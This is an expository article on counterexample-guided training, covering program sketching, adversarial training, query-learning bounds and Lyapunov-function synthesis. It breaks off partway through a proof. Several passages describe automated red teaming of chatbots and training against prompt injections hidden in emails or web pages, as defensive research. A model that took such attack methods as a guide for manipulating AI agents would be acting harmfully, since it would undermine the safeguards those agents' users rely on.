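# What makes a counterexample most useful when training models to meet a specification

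## The loop of finding violations and training on them

Counterexample-guided training is a family of methods for making a model meet a stated requirement. A search looks for an input on which the model breaks the requirement, an update corrects the model on that input, and the search starts again on the updated model. Researchers in several fields arrived at this loop. In program synthesis, where a computer fills in the missing parts of a program, it is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. People who train image classifiers to withstand tampering call it adversarial training. Chatbot developers do something similar when they use one language model to attack another and then train on the successful attacks, a practice that grew out of automated red teaming.

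A flawed model usually fails on many inputs, often infinitely many, and each pass of the loop can use only a few of them, so someone has to choose which failures to look for and how strongly to correct each one. These choices affect how long the loop runs, what kind of model it produces, and sometimes whether it stops at all.

### Specifications and searchers

A *specification* is a requirement that a model's output must meet for every input in a given set. For an image classifier, it might require that every image within a small distance of a given picture of a 7 gets the label 7. For a chatbot, it might require that no question gets an insulting reply. A *counterexample* is an input in that set on which the current model violates the specification. After the next update, the same input may no longer be one.

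In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) turn this yes-or-no question into a number. They use a *satisfaction function*, computed from the model's output, whose value is zero or more exactly when the specification holds at a given input. For the picture of a 7, it could be the classifier's score for 7 minus its highest score for any other digit. Checking the whole specification then means minimising this function over the set of inputs. If the minimum is zero or more, the model meets the specification everywhere in the set. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

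The loop consists of a *learner*, which proposes or updates the model, and a *searcher*, which looks for counterexamples. A searcher that finds a counterexample whenever one exists is called a *verifier*, so when it finds none, that proves there are none. A *falsifier* can miss counterexamples, so a failed search doesn't prove that the model meets the specification. For many common neural networks, a verifier can minimise the satisfaction function exactly by mixed-integer linear programming, but this is slow. A falsifier may simply start somewhere in the input set, follow the slope of the satisfaction function downhill, and report the point it reaches.

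### The loop, and a model with one parameter

In its plainest form the loop runs as follows.

1. Start with the model that does best on its task, ignoring the specification, and with an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Run the searcher on the current model.
3. If the searcher finds no counterexample, stop and return the model.
4. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the list.
5. Let the learner choose the model that does best on the task among those that meet the specification at every input on the list. Go back to step 2.

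A *round* is one pass of the loop, a search followed by an update. The *candidate set* contains all models in the chosen class that are consistent with the counterexamples seen so far, and step 5 picks one of them. *Convergence* means that the searcher finds no more counterexamples for the current model or, if that never happens, that performance stabilizes.

Boetius and colleagues write step 5 as an optimisation problem with one constraint per stored counterexample:

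minimise J(θ) subject to f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, J(θ) measures how badly the model does on its task, and f(θ, x) is the satisfaction function at input x. The full problem has such a constraint for every input in the set, usually infinitely many. The loop replaces them with a short list, which works well when satisfying a few of the constraints on the list is enough to satisfy all the missing ones.

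A model from the same paper with one parameter, θ, illustrates this. It turns an input x into the output θ − x. The output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, with |θ| kept as small as possible. The output can serve as the satisfaction function. Each x requires θ ≥ x, and the constraint at x = 1 implies all the others, so the solution is θ = 1.

With no counterexamples on the list, the learner starts at θ = 0, the smallest |θ|, and the model fails at every x above 0. If the searcher then returns x = 0.5, the candidate set shrinks to θ ≥ 0.5, and the learner picks θ = 0.5. The next search returns 0.8, and the learner moves to 0.8. The search after that returns 1, the learner moves to 1, and one more search finds nothing. This takes three rounds, but it would take only one if the searcher returned x = 1 first. A verifier that may return any counterexample can keep even this loop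 running forever.

### Three forms of the loop

In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006) built the loop for programmers who know the general shape of a fast routine but not its details. The programmer writes a sketch S, which is a program with holes in it, and a slow, simple version P of the same routine. The simple version serves as the specification. The completed sketch must give the same output on every input, so the task is to find values c for the holes such that P(x) = S(x, c) for all x.

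The method uses two SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The fitting solver searches for values c that give the right output on every stored input. The checking solver searches for an input on which the completed sketch and the simple program disagree, and any such input is added to the store. Only the first stored input is random. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a "Hello World" example, a sketch with a missing constant that, multiplied by x, must give x + x. If the random input is 0, every constant fits and the fitting solver may return 7. The checking solver then finds a disagreement, say at x = 1, and 2 is the only constant that fits both inputs.

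This loop must end because the inputs are strings of m bits, so there are at most 2ᵐ counterexamples to find. It stops when it either proves the completed sketch correct or finds that no values fit the stored inputs, which means the sketch itself is wrong. In practice it takes far fewer than 2ᵐ iterations. For example, a checksum routine with 32-bit inputs and 512 unknown bits took 25.

The learner can also be a neural network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes loops that train a network on sampled points and then pass it to a solver for formulas over real numbers. The solver checks whether the network has the required properties over the whole domain and returns the points where they fail. A network that has these properties is a certificate that the physical system it describes behaves in a certain way, such as being stable.

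Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, note that the source of examples in ordinary machine learning is usually fixed by the problem. In this kind of synthesis, designing that source is part of the solution, so the designer can choose what sort of counterexample it returns.

Adversarial training keeps the alternation and gives up the proof. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked on image classifiers that an attacker can fool with changes too small for a person to notice. For each image x with label y, they fix a set S of allowed changes δ. In their main experiments, S contains every change that moves no pixel by more than ε. Training then aims at

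min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the usual training loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low score. The inner maximum is the searcher's task and the outer minimum is the learner's.

Mądry and colleagues search with projected gradient descent. The method starts at a random point among the allowed changes, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range, and repeats. It is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images instead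 of the originals. Danskin's theorem justifies that training step for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily.

This version of the loop doesn't store the violations it finds. Each time an image comes up again, the search starts from a new random point and runs against the current network. The network trains on the worst change found even if it still classifies the changed image correctly, so some of the training examples are not strictly counterexamples. Training stops when the loss levels off or the planned number of steps runs out, even if the search is still finding violations, so many can remain. Under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their MNIST network still labelled 89.3% of test images correctly. The figure was 45.8% on CIFAR10, a harder collection of small colour photographs.

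In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) searched for failures in a chatbot built on the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. Another language model wrote questions for the chatbot, and a classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. Half a million questions, all sampled from a one-line prompt, drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Fine-tuning the question-writing model on the questions that had worked made it draw offensive replies more often. They proposed training the chatbot on its failures, which they called "blue teaming", and training the attacker and chatbot jointly, but did neither.

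Later work searches for violations during training. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defends AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. For each sample in the batch, an attacker model writes candidate injections, a victim model responds, and a judge model scores the responses. The scores guide the next attempts, and the best of 240 goes into training. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), the attacker, defender and evaluator all learn in one training loop, and the evaluator's scores are the defender's reward.

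The weak point of these loops is the judge. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier can raise false alarms and, worse, miss whole kinds of failure. The loop therefore enforces the judge's labels, which may differ from the specification the designers had in mind. Perez and colleagues also treat a search that finds no harmful replies as evidence only of low risk on the distribution of questions tested.

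| | Inductive synthesis | Adversarial training | Automated red teaming with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Solver that fits all stored inputs | Gradient descent on the network's weights | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
| Who checks | A second solver, acting as verifier | Projected gradient descent, a falsifier | Attacker model plus judge, a falsifier |
| What the loop stores | Every counterexample, plus one random input | Nothing; each search starts afresh | Successful attacks, as training data |
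| What ends it | No disagreement left, or no values that fit | Loss levels off, or steps run out | Budget for attacks or training runs out |

### Severity, margin, distance and diversity

Go back to the one-parameter model and stop it at θ = 0.4, so that every x above 0.4 is a counterexample.

*Severity* is how far below zero the satisfaction function falls at a counterexample. At x = 0.5 the output is −0.1 and the severity is 0.1. At x = 1 the severity is 0.6, the highest in the set. For language models, which rarely have such a formula, severity is how bad a judge rates the output, for example the probability a classifier assigns to the reply being offensive.

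The *required margin* is the minimum amount above zero that the satisfaction function must reach at stored counterexamples during training. With a margin of 0.1, step 5 of the loop requires θ − x ≥ 0.1 at each stored x. If the searcher has just returned x = 0.5, the learner moves to 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would move to without a margin. The severity of that counterexample was 0.1 in both cases, since severity is a property of the failure, whereas the designer of the training chooses the margin. In this example, a positive margin is enough to make the loop end.

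*Boundary distance* is how far one can move an input before the model's decision changes. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) has a formula for it under the name of pointwise robustness:

ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust }

The boundary distance is the smallest size of perturbation at which the classifier f stops being robust at x. In the one-parameter model, the two decisions are "at least 0" and "below 0", and the boundary lies at x = θ = 0.4. The input x = 1 is 0.6 away from it and also has a severity of 0.6. These values match only because the output in this example drops by exactly one unit for each unit of x. Ten times the output would be an equally valid satisfaction function, since it always has the same sign as the output, but the severity at x = 1 would then be 6 while the boundary distance stayed at 0.6. Inputs that satisfy the specification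 also have a boundary distance. For example, x = 0.3 lies 0.1 from the boundary but has no severity. In a real network the slope varies from place to place, so a severe counterexample can be close to the boundary and a mild one far from it.

*Diversity* is how different the counterexamples in a batch or archive are from one another, under a stated measure. If the measure is the average gap between pairs, the batch {0.98, 0.99, 1} scores about 0.013 and the batch {0.5, 0.7, 0.9} scores about 0.27. At θ = 0.4, every member of the tight batch is more severe than any member of the spread-out one, and training on the tight batch solves the problem, while training on the other leaves the learner at 0.9. Diversity doesn't help in this example because the learner has only one parameter. A model with many parameters can fail in unrelated ways, and fixing one failure may not fix the others.

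Perez and colleagues measured diversity by Self-BLEU, a score of how much of each question's wording recurs in the others. Their results show that an attacker can find many failures with questions that are very alike. Their most aggressive attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

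### Rounds, computation and the final model

A counterexample can be useful because it reduces the number of rounds of the loop, lowers total computation, or leads to a better final model, but these aims often conflict.

Boetius and colleagues compared a verifier that returns the most severe counterexample with one that stops at the first counterexample it finds. They used both to repair a digit classifier and a set of networks for aircraft control. Using the most severe counterexample led to fewer rounds of repair more often than not, but repair with the verifier that stopped early finished sooner in most cases, because searching for the most severe counterexample took more time than the saved rounds would have.

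The benefit of skipping a round depends on which step takes the most time. In the 25-iteration checksum benchmark of Solar-Lezama and colleagues, checking took about 34 times as long as fitting, so skipping a round mostly saved checking time. In most of their other benchmarks, fitting took longer. For language models, the search is the step that is notoriously compute-intensive, because finding an effective string of words is much harder than adjusting pixels. Chen and colleagues published the attacks their search found so that others can train on them without repeating that computation.

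The quality of the final model is a separate matter. It depends on how widely the model meets the specification and how well it does its task. In the one-parameter example, every θ from 1 upwards meets the specification, but a run with a margin of 0.1 that stores x = 1 ends at 1.1, with a larger |θ| than necessary. In adversarial training, it is usually also unclear how widely the model meets the specification. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against a searcher that takes a single large gradient step, which takes far less computation than 40 small ones. When the allowed changes were large, those networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that this searcher produces, but they did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to the multi-step search.

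## How many candidate models a counterexample rules out

Adding a counterexample to the list removes every model that fails on it from the candidate set. This always includes the current model, but how many others it removes depends on the input. A loop whose counterexamples each remove many candidates needs few rounds.

The candidates that a counterexample rules out are easiest to count when the class of models is finite and exactly one model, the target, is correct. Dana Angluin introduced this setting in 1988 as learning from equivalence queries. The specification requires the model to agree with the target on every input, and the searcher is a verifier. The learner proposes a model, and if it differs from the target, the searcher returns an input on which the two disagree, along with the target's answer.

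*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple class to show how much the number of models ruled out can vary between counterexamples. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and, for each one, a model called a singleton that answers yes on that input and no on all the others. The learner proposes the singleton for input 5, but the target is the singleton for input 700. The two disagree only on inputs 5 and 700. If the searcher returns 5, where the correct answer is no, it rules out one model. If it returns 700, where the correct answer is yes, it rules out 999 models and leaves only the target.

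An adversarial searcher, which always returns the less informative input, can reject 999 proposals before only one candidate is left. A searcher that picks one of the two inputs at random reveals the target half the time, so it needs at most two rounds on average to reveal the target, plus one query to confirm it. Severity does not distinguish the two inputs, because the proposed model gives one plainly wrong answer on each.

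The learner can also limit the adversary by changing what it proposes. Chase and Freitag (2019) point out in *Bounds in Query Learning* that a learner allowed to propose models outside the class can start with one that answers no on every input. This model disagrees with the target on only one input, so even an adversarial searcher has to return that input. The same idea works for any finite class with yes-or-no answers. The learner proposes the majority answer of the remaining candidates at each input, so any counterexample removes at least half of them, and a thousand candidates last at most ten rounds.

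The majority answer may not be a usable model, however. In an example from Braverman and colleagues, the learner is looking for a ranking, and the remaining candidates are ABC, BCA and CAB. Most of these put A before B, most put B before C, and most put C before A, so the majority answers form a cycle rather than a ranking. Braverman and colleagues therefore require the learner to propose only models from the class. Training a network with a fixed architecture imposes the same restriction.

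Chase and Freitag measure the effect of this restriction with the consistency dimension. This is the smallest number c such that the learner may propose every set of answers that looks possible on each group of c inputs, meaning that some candidate model gives the same answers on that group. For the singletons, c is 1,000. The all-no answer looks possible on any 999 inputs, because the one yes could be at the input left out, but it matches no singleton on all 1,000. Chase and Freitag prove that a learner facing an adversarial searcher needs at least c queries, which for the singletons means 999 rejections and one acceptance. If the learner may propose any set of answers, c is 1 and this obstacle disappears.

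### The most helpful searcher and the least helpful one

A searcher that knew the target and wanted to help could choose the inputs that identify it fastest. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the number of labelled inputs that such a searcher needs for the hardest target:

TD(C) = max over targets c in C of [ size of the smallest set of labelled inputs that only c fits ]

The teaching dimension of the 1,000 singletons is 1, because only the target outputs yes on its own input. If the all-no model joins the class, the teaching dimension rises to 1,000. When all-no is the target, each labelled input rules out just one singleton, so the searcher has to show every input. This is the maximum for a class of 1,001 models, since the teaching dimension never exceeds the number of models minus one.

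Jha and Seshia present the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of counterexamples the loop needs. The bound holds if the counterexamples alone have to identify the target, but it can fail because the verifier's acceptance also gives the learner information. In the class of 1,001 models, the learner can propose the all-no model first. The verifier either accepts it or has to return the one input for which the target's output is yes. The loop therefore needs at most one counterexample for any target, although the teaching dimension is 1,000. A lucky or well-chosen proposal can end the loop long before the counterexamples alone would identify a model.

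Finding the fewest inputs that rule out every wrong model is hard even for someone who knows the target and the whole class. Jha and Seshia prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They translate a standard problem, minimum set cover, into this one. Each item to cover becomes a wrong model, and each available set becomes an input that rules out the models in that set. The fewest inputs that rule out every wrong model then correspond to the fewest sets that cover every item. In practice, search methods have to rely on more easily computed signs that a counterexample will rule out many models, such as its severity.

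The *Littlestone dimension* describes the other extreme, a searcher that reveals as little as possible. It is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which each node holds an input and has one branch for each of the two answers, and every path from top to bottom matches the answers of some model in the class. An adversarial searcher can start at the top, declare the opposite of the learner's answer correct at each node, and follow that branch down, because some model in the class will always fit the answers it has declared.

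Suppose there are eight models over the inputs 1 to 7, and each answers yes from some threshold upwards, with thresholds from 1 to 8. A tree with input 4 at the top, 2 and 6 below it, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 at the bottom has eight paths, each matching one threshold, so the dimension is 3. The singletons have dimension 1 because, whichever input is at the top, its yes branch matches only one model and the tree cannot continue there. The dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of models, which is about 10 for a thousand models, but it can be much less.

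Chase and Freitag restate Nick Littlestone's 1988 result that a learner allowed to propose any model needs at most one more query than the Littlestone dimension, even against an adversarial searcher. No learner can guarantee fewer. At each input, the learner proposes the answer that would leave the candidate set with the larger dimension. Any counterexample then leaves only candidates that give the other answer at that input, so the dimension drops by at least one. For the singletons, the learner needs two queries, first the all-no model and then the target.

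### Whether simpler counterexamples let the loop find more

In an infinite class, the loop may never settle on a correct model, so the kind of counterexample could affect which models the loop can find at all. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, took this question from debugging, where a small failing input often makes the bug easier to locate.

In one example, a program has to accept the points with whole-number coordinates in the square from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and reject all others. The candidates are all the rectangles on the grid, and the learner starts with a program that accepts everything. If the searcher always returns the failing point nearest the centre, the points (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0) can determine all four sides. If it may return any failing point, the first could be (0, 1000), which leaves the top side free to be almost anywhere.

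Their fuller theory covers programs that accept or reject natural numbers. The learner receives a stream of numbers that the target accepts. Each time the learner proposes a program, the searcher returns a number that the program wrongly accepts, if one exists. The loop succeeds if the proposals eventually settle on a correct program, even if the learner cannot determine that they have.

In this setting, Jha and Seshia prove that a loop with minimal counterexamples can find exactly the same programs as a loop with arbitrary ones. A minimal counterexample is also a counterexample, so one direction is immediate. For the other, they show that a learner can work out the minimal counterexample from an arbitrary one:

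1. The searcher returns, say, 50 for the current program. The minimal counterexample is then at most 50.
2. The learner goes through the smaller numbers that the current program accepts. For each one it proposes a program that accepts that number and nothing else.
3. The searcher returns a counterexample to such a program exactly when the target rejects the number. The first number for which this happens is the minimal counterexample. If it never happens, the minimal counterexample is 50.

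The learner only has to store how far it has got, so the argument also works when its memory is limited. But recovering this one counterexample can take 50 extra searches, and could take a million if the searcher had returned 1,000,000. The theorem is about what the loop can find, and Jha and Seshia leave the speed of convergence to future work. A searcher that returns minimal counterexamples might still save many rounds.

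A fixed limit on the size of counterexamples makes the loop weaker. Bounded model checking has such a limit, because it examines only runs of a system up to a certain length. Suppose the target accepts either every number or every number except one. With an unrestricted searcher, the learner proposes the program that accepts everything, and the searcher returns the exception if there is one. If the searcher can return only numbers below 100 and the exception is 5,000, it returns nothing, just as it would if there were no exception. The learner can't tell the two cases apart from the stream of accepted numbers either, because 5,000 may be missing only because it hasn't come up yet.

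Jha and Seshia also study a moving limit, under which the searcher may return only counterexamples smaller than some number that the learner has already seen the target accept. Testers do something similar when they look for bugs by altering runs that are known to be correct. This limit can also exclude every counterexample. If the target accepts either all numbers or all numbers up to some maximum, any number a candidate wrongly accepts is larger than every number the target accepts, so the searcher never returns it. For a learner with unlimited memory, an unrestricted searcher is at least as good, because the learner could store all the examples and apply the limit itself.

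For a learner with limited memory, Jha and Seshia find that neither kind of searcher is always better. The moving limit depends on which numbers have come up so far, so the searcher's responses carry information about examples the learner has forgotten. In their proof, the learner proposes programs that accept only a single number it knows to be wrong. It works out how large the past examples were from whether the searcher returns a counterexample, and can then test the numbers below that size one at a time.

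This advantage looks fragile because it seems to depend on not letting the learner go through all the numbers in turn. An unrestricted searcher also responds to programs that accept a single number, as the simulation of minimal counterexamples requires. A learner that can keep a counter could therefore try every number and would eventually settle on the set it has to reconstruct as well, since that set is finite. The losses caused by the two limits don't depend on such details and are more useful to someone designing a searcher.

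### Random and symmetric searchers

If the class of candidates is finite and each counterexample removes at least one, the loop always ends, and the remaining question is how soon. Angluin and Dohrn (2017) studied random counterexamples, which a searcher finds by drawing inputs from a fixed distribution until the proposal and the target disagree on one. According to *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, 2023), they proved that a learner given such counterexamples can find any target in a class of n models with an average of at most log₂ n queries. For a thousand models, that is at most about 10 queries on average, whatever the models are.

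Angluin and Dohrn also looked for a bound that depends on the structure of the class instead of its size. They tried the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, but it gives only a lower bound on the average number of queries. Chase and colleagues showed that this average is at most twice the Littlestone dimension. For the thousand singletons, this reduces the upper bound from 10 to 2.

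For each model it might propose and each possible target, their learner computes how far a random counterexample would lower the Littlestone dimension on average. It then proposes the model whose smallest average drop across all targets is largest. Chase and colleagues prove that there is always a model with an average drop of at least one half, whatever the target.

Braverman and colleagues found that the searcher doesn't have to be random. It is enough for it to be *symmetric*, which means that its choice would stay the same if the proposal h and the target c swapped roles:

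CE(h, c | history) = CE(c, h | history)

Here CE is the counterexample that the searcher returns or, for a random searcher, the distribution from which it draws. The random searcher is symmetric because h and c disagree on the same inputs whichever of them is the target. A searcher that checks inputs in a fixed order, such as simplest to most complex, and returns the first disagreement is also symmetric. The adversary in the singleton example is not symmetric, because it returns 5 when the proposal is 5 and the target is 700, but would return 700 if the roles were swapped.

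Suppose the candidate set has dimension d and the searcher returns an input x on which h and c disagree. The candidates that agree with h on x and those that agree with c cannot both have dimension d, because joining their two trees under x would make a tree of depth d + 1. So x lowers the dimension if c is the target, if h is the target, or in both cases. Symmetry helps because the searcher cannot use which of the two is the target to avoid inputs that lower the dimension.

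If the learner drew its proposal from the same distribution as the target, the dimension would therefore fall at least half the time, unless the proposal was already correct. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games between two players with opposed interests, turns this into a stronger statement. It guarantees a single way of randomising the proposals that works at least half the time against every target. Let E(k) be the largest average number of queries still to come when the dimension is k. Then

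E(k) ≤ 1 + ½ E(k) + ½ E(k − 1)

which rearranges to E(k) ≤ E(k − 1) + 2. At dimension 0 one candidate is left and one query confirms it, so the total is at most 2d + 1. For the singletons this is 3, the same as the count above.

Braverman and colleagues also show that this bound is tight up to a constant factor for every finite class. They use the deepest tree of the class to construct a symmetric searcher, which returns the input where the proposal's path and the target's path separate. Against a random target, each query moves the learner down the tree by at most two levels on average, so the learner needs at least d/2 queries.

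The learner has to know the search rule and use it. Suppose the searcher returns the smallest number on which the proposed singleton and the target disagree. If the learner proposes the singletons for 1, 2, 3 and so on, the smallest disagreement is always the learner's own number, and isolating the target can take 999 rounds. If it proposes the singleton for 1,000 first, the smallest disagreement is the target's number, and one round is enough.

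Minimal counterexamples can thus make a loop much faster, even though they don't extend what it can find. But this doesn't carry over directly to Jha and Seshia's setting, where the searcher returns only inputs that the current program wrongly accepts, never ones it wrongly rejects. With singletons, such a searcher would always return the learner's own number.

The same example shows why the class has to be finite. If the class has a singleton for every natural number, the learner has no largest number to propose. However the learner chooses its proposals, even at random, the target can be so large that the smallest disagreement is almost always the learner's own number. The minimax theorem fails and no bound covers all targets, although the Littlestone dimension is still 1. Random counterexamples have the same problem if, for example, input n has probability 2⁻ⁿ, because a large target is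 almost never drawn as the counterexample.

Chase and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the target is random too. For a countable class of dimension d, they give an algorithm that uses on the order of d queries on average, up to logarithmic factors. A few distant targets may still take many queries, but they are rare enough that the average stays within this bound.

All these bounds count queries and leave out computation. In every round, the learner must compute the Littlestone dimension of many candidate sets, which is feasible for small classes but not for a large neural network. For larger models, though, the value of a counterexample still depends on the proposal it refutes.

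### Cutting a space of parameters

When parameters are continuous, there are infinitely many candidates, so we measure the volume of candidates ruled out instead of counting them. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, prove a volume-based bound for a loop that designs controllers. In one of their examples, the controller brings a cart on a spring to rest by moving a weighted arm that rotates inside the cart.

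To guarantee that a controller can do this, they look for a control Lyapunov function. It works like an energy. It is zero when the system is at rest and positive in every other state, and in every such state some control input makes it fall. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan fix a list of simple functions g₁, …, gᵣ and search for coefficients c₁, …, cᵣ such that

V(x) = c₁g₁(x) + … + cᵣgᵣ(x)

is a control Lyapunov function. The state of the cart and arm consists of four numbers. There are ten ways to multiply two of them together, counting squares, and these products are the simple functions, so r = 10.

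The verifier looks for a state x at which the current V fails. The loop then gets a control input u for that state from a demonstrator, an existing controller that is slow and has no proof of correctness. Every later candidate must be positive at x and must decrease when the controller applies u there. Because x and u are known, both conditions are linear in the coefficients, and each confines the candidates to one side of a flat surface. The candidate set is therefore a polytope, a region with flat sides, and each counterexample removes part of it.

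The demonstrator keeps the conditions linear by fixing the control input at x. Without it, the second condition would be that *some* control input makes V fall at x, and the set of coefficients that meet this condition can be non-convex. Relying on the demonstrated input means the loop can discard a valid function that needs a different input at x. An unreliable demonstrator can make the loop fail, but it can't cause a wrong answer, since the verifier checks the final function without using the demonstrator.

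The new cut always removes the current candidate. It may remove only a corner of the polytope if the candidate is close to that corner, but any cut removes a substantial part if the candidate is near the middle. The learner in the one-parameter example made the worst choice because it always proposed the end of the remaining interval, where a counterexample could remove an arbitrarily thin slice. With a bounded interval, each counterexample would have removed at least half of what remained if the learner had proposed the midpoint.

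Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan propose the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the polytope. A result from convex optimisation then guarantees that, whatever counterexample the verifier returns, the largest ellipsoid in the new polytope has at most 8/9 of the volume of the old one. The loop starts with an ellipsoid no larger than a ball of radius Δ. It gives up when the ellipsoid is smaller than a ball of radius δ, because the remaining candidates then have no room for an error of δ in every direction. The number of rounds is at most

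r × ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8)

For ten coefficients and a ratio Δ/δ of 1,000, the volume has to shrink by a factor of 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰. The bound is 10 × 6.908 / 0.1178, or about 587 rounds. If the loop runs that many rounds without finding a valid function, the class contains none that both agrees with the demonstrator and tolerates errors of size δ.

At this ratio, the bound grows by about 59 rounds for each parameter. It is much less sensitive to precision, since raising the ratio from a thousand to a million only doubles the bound. A model with a million parameters would have a bound of about 59 million rounds, each requiring a complete search by a verifier, so the method suits only small models, even when all its assumptions hold.

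If the learner instead proposes the centre of gravity, each cut leaves less than 64% of the polytope's volume, and the same reduction by 10³⁰ would take about 151 rounds. But finding the centre of gravity takes a very large amount of computation. The centre of the largest ball that fits inside the polytope is easy to compute and often works well, but it has no comparable guarantee.

Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use the analytic centre, the point at which the product of the slacks in all the constraints is largest. Their controller is a neural network that is already trained and stays fixed, so the loop searches only for the coefficients of a function that proves the system stable, and these still enter the constraints linearly. They prove that the loop finds such a function in finitely many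 rounds if the set of valid coefficients has some volume. The bound of 587 rounds depends on the radius δ in a similar way. If the valid set has no volume, for example because it is a single point, the candidate set can keep shrinking and the loop may never find a solution.

### Choosing the candidate or the counterexample

The bound of 587 rounds comes entirely from how the candidate is chosen. It holds for any counterexample, so the verifier can stop at the first one it finds. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan also tried having the verifier return the state at which the current function violated its conditions most. This significantly reduced the number of rounds in practice, but they could not prove a better bound.

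The geometry makes both findings plausible. If a constraint on the coefficients c has the form a·c ≥ b, the severity of the counterexample is b − a·c, the current candidate's shortfall. A larger shortfall moves the cut further beyond the candidate, so it removes more of the polytope. In the worst case, however, even the most severe violation is slight, so the cut passes almost through the centre and the learner gets little more than the 8/9 it would have had anyway.

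Severity also depends on how steeply the satisfaction function changes with the parameters. Suppose the current candidate has c₁ = 0. A counterexample that requires c₁ − 0.5 ≥ 0 has a severity of 0.5 and removes every candidate with c₁ below 0.5. Another that requires 10c₁ − 1 ≥ 0 has a severity of 1 but removes only candidates with c₁ below 0.1. Dividing the severity by the length of the vector a gives the distance from the candidate to the cut. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan likewise treat the shortfall as a measure of distance only if that length stays constant.

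A well-chosen counterexample can rule out far more models than a centred candidate does. Input 700 ended the singleton search in one round, as x = 1 did for the one-parameter model. But a searcher can count on such a result only if it can identify the input that rules out the most models, which may be harder than solving the original problem. Choosing a centred candidate gives steady progress with any verifier. The two methods can be combined, and where both are practical it makes sense to start with the centred candidate, because it guarantees progress.

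A control Lyapunov function only has to be valid, so any point in the polytope will do, including the centre. A repaired classifier also has to perform its task, and the candidate that does this best often lies on the edge of the candidate set, as close to the original model as the constraints allow. Choosing the centre instead would make the loop converge sooner but would reduce task performance somewhat in every round.

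The larger obstacle is that the argument only works if the constraints are linear in the parameters, or at least if the candidate set has no dents or gaps. Otherwise, proposing a central candidate doesn't guarantee a large cut. Suppose there is a single parameter c between −1 and 1, and the learner proposes the centre, c = 0. A counterexample that requires c² ≥ 0.01 removes only the values between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the interval, and splits the remaining candidates into two pieces. If it required c² ≥ 0.0001 instead, it would remove only a hundredth.

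The output of a neural network is linear in the weights of its last layer, so the argument could apply when only that layer is trained. In most training the other layers change too, and the argument does not apply. The learner then has no centre with a known guarantee to propose, and gradient descent produces the next model without regard to how many candidates a counterexample would then rule out. The designer can still choose which counterexample to give the learner.

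## Severity when a verifier checks every round

A searcher usually can't determine how many models a counterexample rules out, but it can compute how badly the current model fails on it. Boetius and colleagues studied two searchers, one that uses this information and one that doesn't. The *optimal verifier* always returns the most severe counterexample, while the *early-exit verifier* stops at the first one it finds, however mild.

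With either verifier, a loop that ends returns the best model that meets the specification. The last proposal meets the specification everywhere, and it does at least as well on the task as every other model that fits the stored counterexamples. Every model that meets the whole specification also fits those counterexamples, so none can do better. Severity can still change whether the loop ends and how soon.

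### A loop that never gets past one half

In the one-parameter model, an optimal verifier returns x = 1 straight away, so one correction is enough.

An early-exit verifier may instead return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, where the counterexample in round N is

x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2)

The learner always moves θ just far enough to satisfy the latest counterexample, so the next number in the sequence is again a violation. After 98 rounds θ has reached 0.49, and it never passes 1/2, although the specification requires 1. Boetius and colleagues use this sequence to prove that an early-exit verifier can keep the loop running forever, even for a linear model.

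The counterexample in round 98 has a severity of about 0.0001, while the severity at x = 1 is still about 0.51. The verifier returns milder and milder violations and never returns the severe ones. Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios (2019), in *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods*, found the same flaw in a published method for optimisation under infinitely many constraints. The method's convergence proof allowed the search to return any violation. They built an example in which the proposals approach 0, although the solution is −1/2.

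They also proved that a much weaker condition than optimality repairs the method. It is enough that every counterexample is at least a fixed fraction α of the worst severity, for example half. Their proof needs a closed and bounded set of parameters, a closed and bounded set of inputs, continuous functions, and a learner that finds the true optimum in every round. It runs as follows:

1. The parameters lie in a bounded set, so infinitely many proposals must crowd together around some point.
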